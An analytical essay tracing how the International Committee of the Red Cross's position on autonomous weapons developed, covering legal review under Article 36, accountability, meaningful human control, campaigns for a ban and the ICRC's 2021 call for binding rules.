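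The ICRC wrote in 2015 that a weapon's behaviour must be predictable enough for an accurate review, since reviewers cannot approve effects they cannot foresee. Testing is the main way to foresee them, but the 2014 document noted that testers can try only an insignificant fraction of the situations an autonomous weapon might meet. Testers also had no standard methods, so reviewers had no agreed way to judge how much a successful test proved. Ansell said that safety-critical aircraft software always gave the same output for the same input. Many of the better techniques for object recognition and planning did not, and regulators had no way to certify them for uses such as weapons release.

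When a weapon is too unpredictable, reviewers can reject it or require more human control. The ICRC acknowledged that more human control might limit or even remove the weapon's autonomy. If an operator has to approve each target, for example, the weapon no longer meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Article 36 binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States is not a party, but its 2012 directive required one legal review before formal development and another before fielding. Schmitt argued that customary law requires every state to review a new weapon before using it, though others disagree. In 2014 at least nine states were known to have formal review procedures, while more than 170 were party to the Protocol. Because states rarely publish their findings, outsiders can seldom check how strict a review was. Sassòli feared that a state that had spent heavily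 on a weapon would find it nearly impossible to conclude it was unlawful, and he suggested constant reviews during development.

### Who is responsible for a violation

At San Remo, Spoerri was not convinced that autonomous weapons would end accountability. He reasoned that someone would always have switched the robot on, and that this person and their side in the war would be responsible for the decision (Kellenberger and Spoerri). He compared the case to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who brings a broom to life and cannot stop it. A few weeks later, the ICRC left the question open in its 2011 report.

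Spoerri's answer identifies a person, but a criminal court usually must also find that the person had the necessary knowledge or intent. Heyns asked the 2014 meeting how a commander could be expected to "foresee the unforeseeable". Commanders would say they had relied on the experts, while each programmer might have written only one part of the software. Sassòli thought a commander should be responsible in much the same way as a soldier who fires a mortar. The commander would have to know what the weapon could and could not do, but would not have to understand the programming.

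The ICRC said in 2015 that a commander would be liable for sending an anti-personnel weapon that could not distinguish civilians from combatants into a populated area. A commander who knowingly used a weapon with unpredictable effects might be criminally responsible for serious violations if the decision was reckless. Programmers would be liable if they deliberately programmed a weapon to commit war crimes, but otherwise they might know nothing about the situation in which someone later used it. Programmers and manufacturers could also face product liability claims for errors and malfunctions. But Heyns had warned that war victims might lack the money to sue and would probably live in another country.

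The remaining case is a commander who uses a tested weapon in good faith, and the weapon does something nobody expected. Ordinary weapons malfunction too. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun in automatic mode killed nine soldiers during an exercise, and an inquiry blamed a mechanical fault. Such cases would be more common with autonomous weapons if their behaviour was unpredictable even when they were working normally.

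State responsibility fills some of this gap. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is convicted, and the ICRC added that it could be liable for violations caused by a weapon it had not properly tested or reviewed. The 2014 paper noted, however, that courts rarely find states responsible for serious violations of IHL. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that it would be wrong to give up a weapon that reduced harm just to ensure that a person could always be held accountable. Their argument depends on the weapon reducing harm, which nobody had demonstrated.

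### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the technical evidence from 2014 is now out of date. A robotics expert told the ICRC's meeting that robots were incapable of complex reasoning, and the ICRC summary described visual recognition as unreliable. Software has since become much better at both. The forecasts of lawful or highly capable weapons are harder to judge. Arkin's forecast of ten to twenty years runs until 2031. According to Sassòli in 2014, people agreed that weapons able to choose targets in open, changing surroundings could exist within twenty years. The ICRC did not say how long its "foreseeable future" would last.

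The software in autonomous weapons has changed more than the way armed forces use them. According to the ICRC position paper, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a human supervisor. Mines are the main exception. But armed forces are also developing swarms, using AI to help find targets, and buying loitering munitions for offensive use.

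The ICRC's legal argument has changed more. In 2015 the ICRC asked whether programmers could make a weapon capable of legal assessments. It now says that the people using the weapon must comply with the law, however sophisticated the weapon is. Because they do not know exactly what it will strike or when, they must be satisfied, when they activate it, that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. This also settles when the proportionality assessment has to take place, which the 2014 drafters had left open. A commander might be able to meet this standard with a weapon that recognises a type of military submarine by its sonar signature. It would be much harder with one that attacks trucks used by soldiers, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks.

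The new argument depends less on the limits of software, but it still includes technical claims. For example, the position paper states that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret ambiguous gestures of surrender, citing a 2015 article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow rather than tests of current systems. The ICRC's argument about the trade-off between predictability and judgement is better. A weapon that follows a fixed target profile is easier to predict but misses much of the context. A weapon that learns might take more of it into account, but if its users cannot predict or explain what it will do, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate.

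## Caution without a call for a ban

The ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the law except in the simplest settings, but it did not ask states to prohibit them until 2021. Campaigners had been asking for a ban since 2012.

### What the ICRC asked for, and when

In 2011 the ICRC asked states to assess the humanitarian consequences of new weapon technologies, and not to use them prematurely where they could not guarantee respect for the law. By the summer of 2013 there were public calls for a ban on autonomous weapons and for a moratorium, a temporary halt to developing or using them. The ICRC responded on 2 September 2013 in a page of frequently asked questions. In the French version, *Armes autonomes* (2013), it wrote that it was not joining these calls "pour l'heure" (for now). It urged states to consider the legal, ethical and societal questions before developing or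 deploying autonomous weapons, and to ensure that nobody used them unless compliance with the law was certain.

That last request comes close to a moratorium on use, but each state would still decide whether its own weapon complied, and any state could still build one. The wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement asked for less. Its Council of Delegates called on states that year to "fully consider the potential humanitarian impact" (Davison and Sverre, 2022, *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*).

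The ICRC issued a new version after its expert meeting of March 2014. It again said that it "has not joined these calls for now", but it now wanted states to consider the questions before autonomous weapons were "further developed or deployed". The word "further" was new. In 2013 the ICRC had still contrasted autonomous weapons with highly automated missile defences, but the later version counts some of those defences as autonomous. Since states already had these weapons, the ICRC could not reasonably ask them to consider the questions before developing any.

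At the first CCW talks, in May 2014, the ICRC put six questions to governments:

- What should the discussions cover?
- What is "meaningful human control"?
- What can existing weapons teach?
- How would more autonomy affect compliance with the law?
- Are autonomous weapons necessary?
- Are they ethically acceptable?

The question about necessity was probably the most awkward for supporters of the weapons. The ICRC suggested that autonomy might not be needed in most circumstances if a remotely operated weapon could do the same job. It did not put this question to states again in its opening statement of April 2015 or in its 2015 report.

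In that opening statement the ICRC said it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". The autonomous weapons section of its report for the December 2015 conference mentions neither a ban nor a moratorium. The omission might suggest that the ICRC's position was softening, though it also had less need to answer campaigners in a survey of legal problems than in a speech at the CCW.

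### The calls for a ban or a moratorium

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on legal review, called for a ban in March 2012. Bobillier includes its statement in a teaching case for the ICRC's online casebook. Article 36 compared armed robots with landmines and described both as "killing by machine", because both use force in response to a signal, such as the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor.

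In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Some of its reasons would apply even to a robot that obeyed the law. A soldier may hold fire when a child points a gun, although the law might permit shooting, and troops may refuse an order to fire on their own people, but Human Rights Watch expected robots to do neither. It also feared that leaders would go to war more readily if they risked no soldiers.

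Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. According to the campaign's *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*, the ICRC sent an observer to the campaign's first conference and was consulting others while it considered its position.

The ICRC's journal had already published the philosopher Peter Asaro's case for a ban, in its issue dated summer 2012. Asaro argued that the laws of war and human rights law imply a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use to be legitimate. Better software would not satisfy this duty, because the duty requires a human to make the judgement. The ICRC did not adopt the argument, and articles in the journal express their authors' own views.

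In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed a moratorium until states agreed on rules. He noted that autonomous robots might be harder to restrict than other weapons because they combine several technologies, many of which have other uses. He also cited experts who argued that rules should address how people use such robots rather than the robots themselves.

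Ninety countries attended the CCW talks of April 2015. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), written for the Campaign, records that Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their support for a ban, and that Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine supported one for the first time. The United Kingdom saw "no reason to believe" that existing law could not deal with growing automation, and Canada also thought the law broad enough. Both countries, along with France and Japan, said they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons, but none of the four supported a ban. Only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them.

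### Why the ICRC held back

The ICRC's main reason for not calling for a ban, given in April 2015, was that its thinking "continues to evolve" as it learned more about the technology, the military purposes of autonomy, and the resulting legal and ethical problems. It also wanted to discuss real weapons, and in its November 2014 statement, *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, it asked states to avoid scenarios that were "currently unrealistic".

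Other explanations are inferences. One is the breadth of the ICRC's definition, since a ban on everything it covered would have included missile defences. Another is that nobody had documented much harm from autonomous weapons. The ICRC was quite willing to ask for new law on other weapons. In the same November 2014 statement it said that "new rules are needed" on anti-vehicle mines, and it repeated this a year later in the ICRC's *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). In its 2015 report the ICRC also opposed the use of explosive weapons with a wide impact area in densely populated places, where its staff had seen the results first-hand. (By the definition it uses today, the mines were autonomous weapons too, so it was already asking for new rules on one kind without calling it that.)

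The ICRC may also have wanted to keep the trust of armed forces, though it did not give this as a reason. It was asking governments to share their legal reviews and their experience with existing weapons, and a campaign against those weapons might have made them less willing to do so.

A lack of victims cannot be the whole explanation, because the ICRC had supported a preventive ban before. It had campaigned for the CCW protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, which states adopted in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. Human Rights Watch raised this precedent at the April 2015 meeting, saying that military lawyers had called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unwise, and had been wrong each time.

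The comparison is limited, however, because the laser protocol covers only a device built to cause one injury, not the lasers armies use to measure distance or guide bombs. Autonomy is a way of choosing targets that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and the harm depends largely on where and against whom people use the weapon. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the April 2015 meeting that defining autonomy was "straight-forward". Even if he was right, states would still have had to decide which autonomous weapons to ban.

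The laser case also suggests that the ICRC was not unusually slow. It began holding expert meetings on blinding lasers in 1989, six years before the ban. It held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2014, so less than two years had passed by the end of 2015.

Spoerri said at San Remo in 2011 that inherently unlawful weapons must be banned. The ICRC did not consider autonomous weapons inherently unlawful as a class, since it accepted that some might be lawful in narrow circumstances. But by 2015 it had written that using a weapon with unpredictable effects would create a "significant risk" of violations. It still left such weapons to legal review that year, although it could have proposed banning them without affecting missile defences, as it did in 2021.

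### The moral objection

The ICRC also had a moral concern that more reliable software would not remove. In 2015 it asked whether the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, allowed machines to decide by themselves who lives and who dies, "irrespective of their compliance with IHL". Some experts at its 2014 meeting had argued that how people are killed matters even when they are lawful targets, and that respect for human dignity requires a human to make the decision to kill.

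The ICRC came close to endorsing this view. In May 2014 it spoke of "a sense of deep discomfort" with any weapon that puts the use of force beyond human control, and it repeated the phrase in both its 2015 texts. At first it did not say whose discomfort this was. In the 2015 report it attributed the feeling to debates among states, experts, civil society and the public, but it cited no surveys. In April 2016 the ICRC went further and said humanity "may very well insist" on humans making decisions to kill or destroy, whether or not the weapons were lawful.

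It is uncertain whether discomfort with a weapon can make it unlawful. The ICRC noted in 2015 that the International Court of Justice had called the Martens Clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology. At the April 2015 talks, Russia described the clause as part of customary law. Greece asked what the legal basis for a ban would be if autonomous weapons could fully comply with the laws of war. It could identify only the Martens Clause, and doubted that such a general principle was enough to create new binding rules.

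Canada countered by asking about the dignity of people whose lives the weapons might save. If autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, opposing them on grounds of dignity would mean accepting some additional deaths. The ICRC did not say whether it would accept those deaths. It asked states whether it would be morally acceptable for a machine to make life-and-death decisions, "and if so under what circumstances".

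### Human control as the middle course

The ICRC was uncomfortable with weapons beyond human control but could still accept a ship's missile defence if the crew controlled it closely enough. The debate therefore turned to how much control was enough. Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", and in May 2014 the ICRC asked states what it meant. In April 2015 the ICRC wanted states to agree on a framework for deciding what makes control meaningful or adequate, in which situations, and at which stage (programming, deployment or targeting). In the report that October, it called on states to take "concrete steps to prevent the loss of human control".

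More than half of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate of April 2015 expressed interest in meaningful human control, but they did not agree on what it was. France called the notion "too vague", India said its doubts had deepened, and the United States preferred to speak of human judgement. China warned against assuming that states that had said nothing were in favour. The ICRC wrote in 2015 of "broad agreement" that "meaningful, appropriate or effective" control must remain, but its use of three adjectives partly hid the disagreement.

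The important question was whether a person has to control each attack or only the decision to use the weapon. Suppose a ship's crew switches on a defensive gun for ten minutes, and the gun fires at four missiles. Article 36 wanted meaningful control over every individual attack. If this means that a sailor must approve each shot, the gun is no longer autonomous under the ICRC's definition, and the requirement amounts to a ban. Wareham accepted this, writing that requiring meaningful control would have the same result as banning fully autonomous weapons. Israel expected people to exercise judgement when they developed, tested and approved a weapon and when they decided to use it, a standard that almost any properly tested weapon could meet.

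The ICRC did not choose between these views. In 2015 it said that the control needed would depend on the weapon, its task, its surroundings and its targets. In *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), it asked whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks targets. It listed matters for further work, including how predictable and reliable the weapon is, what its users know about it and the situation, whether they can intervene, and who is accountable afterwards.

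Campaigners for a ban and governments that opposed one could both support this approach, which helped keep them in the same discussion. It also let a government endorse human control without giving up any weapon it had or wanted.

### Leaving states to judge their own weapons

Until states agreed on limits, the main specific safeguard was each state's legal review of its own weapons. Heyns called this "internal introspection, not external inspection". At the 2015 talks, the NGO Article 36 objected that few states carried out reviews, and that those that did disclosed little about them and applied different standards. China asked why states had needed the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 of the Protocol already existed.

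Boothby and another legal expert, Eric Talbot Jensen, recommended legal reviews instead of a ban or moratorium. The United States suggested a document setting out a good review process, as an interim step that would not endorse autonomous weapons. India worried that talking only about transparency would legitimise their production.

The ICRC agreed with much of the criticism. Its legal expert Kathleen Lawand told the meeting there were too many issues to leave to national reviews alone. She also warned that states might apply the law inconsistently, which, in Wareham's summary, could require prohibiting a specific weapon outright. In its closing statement, the ICRC said encouraging reviews was "not a substitute" for considering options at the international level. A year later it acknowledged that few states carried out reviews, but still called them a critical measure that would complement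 the CCW talks. This is a reasonable defence of legal review, but it does not address the objection that a state might approve a weapon other states would reject.

### The call for new law

In May 2021 Peter Maurer, Kellenberger's successor, announced that the ICRC wanted new, legally binding rules. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, he recommended two prohibitions, for different reasons. He wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons mainly because their effects would be indiscriminate. He based the ban on using autonomous weapons against people on both the moral objection and the rules protecting civilians and soldiers who are *hors de combat*. For all other autonomous weapons, he proposed limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces may use them. He also proposed requiring human supervision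 and the ability to intervene. A missile defence could keep operating under these rules, so the ICRC could keep its broad definition and still ask for bans.

Maurer also said that the ICRC had urged states to adopt "internationally agreed limits" since 2015. This is a generous description of its statements that year. It had asked states to agree on a framework for human control, to consider international options for addressing the limits to autonomy, and to take concrete steps. It had also written that experience with existing weapons could show where the limits "should lie". These statements all point towards agreed limits, but the ICRC did not plainly ask states to adopt any. In April 2016, long before Maurer's speech, it described its earlier requests more clearly, saying that it "has called on States to set limits on autonomy". In the published version of the 2021 position, the ICRC cites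 its own documents from 2014 and from 2016 onwards, but none from 2015.

In May 2023 the ICRC urged states to negotiate a treaty, and that October its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly appealed to them to conclude one by 2026. States have since discussed the subject in two forums. The CCW expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 states told the group to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the CCW review conference in 2026. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York in 2025. In its position paper, updated in March 2026, the ICRC still argued for binding rules, because existing law did not answer every question and states disagreed about what it required.
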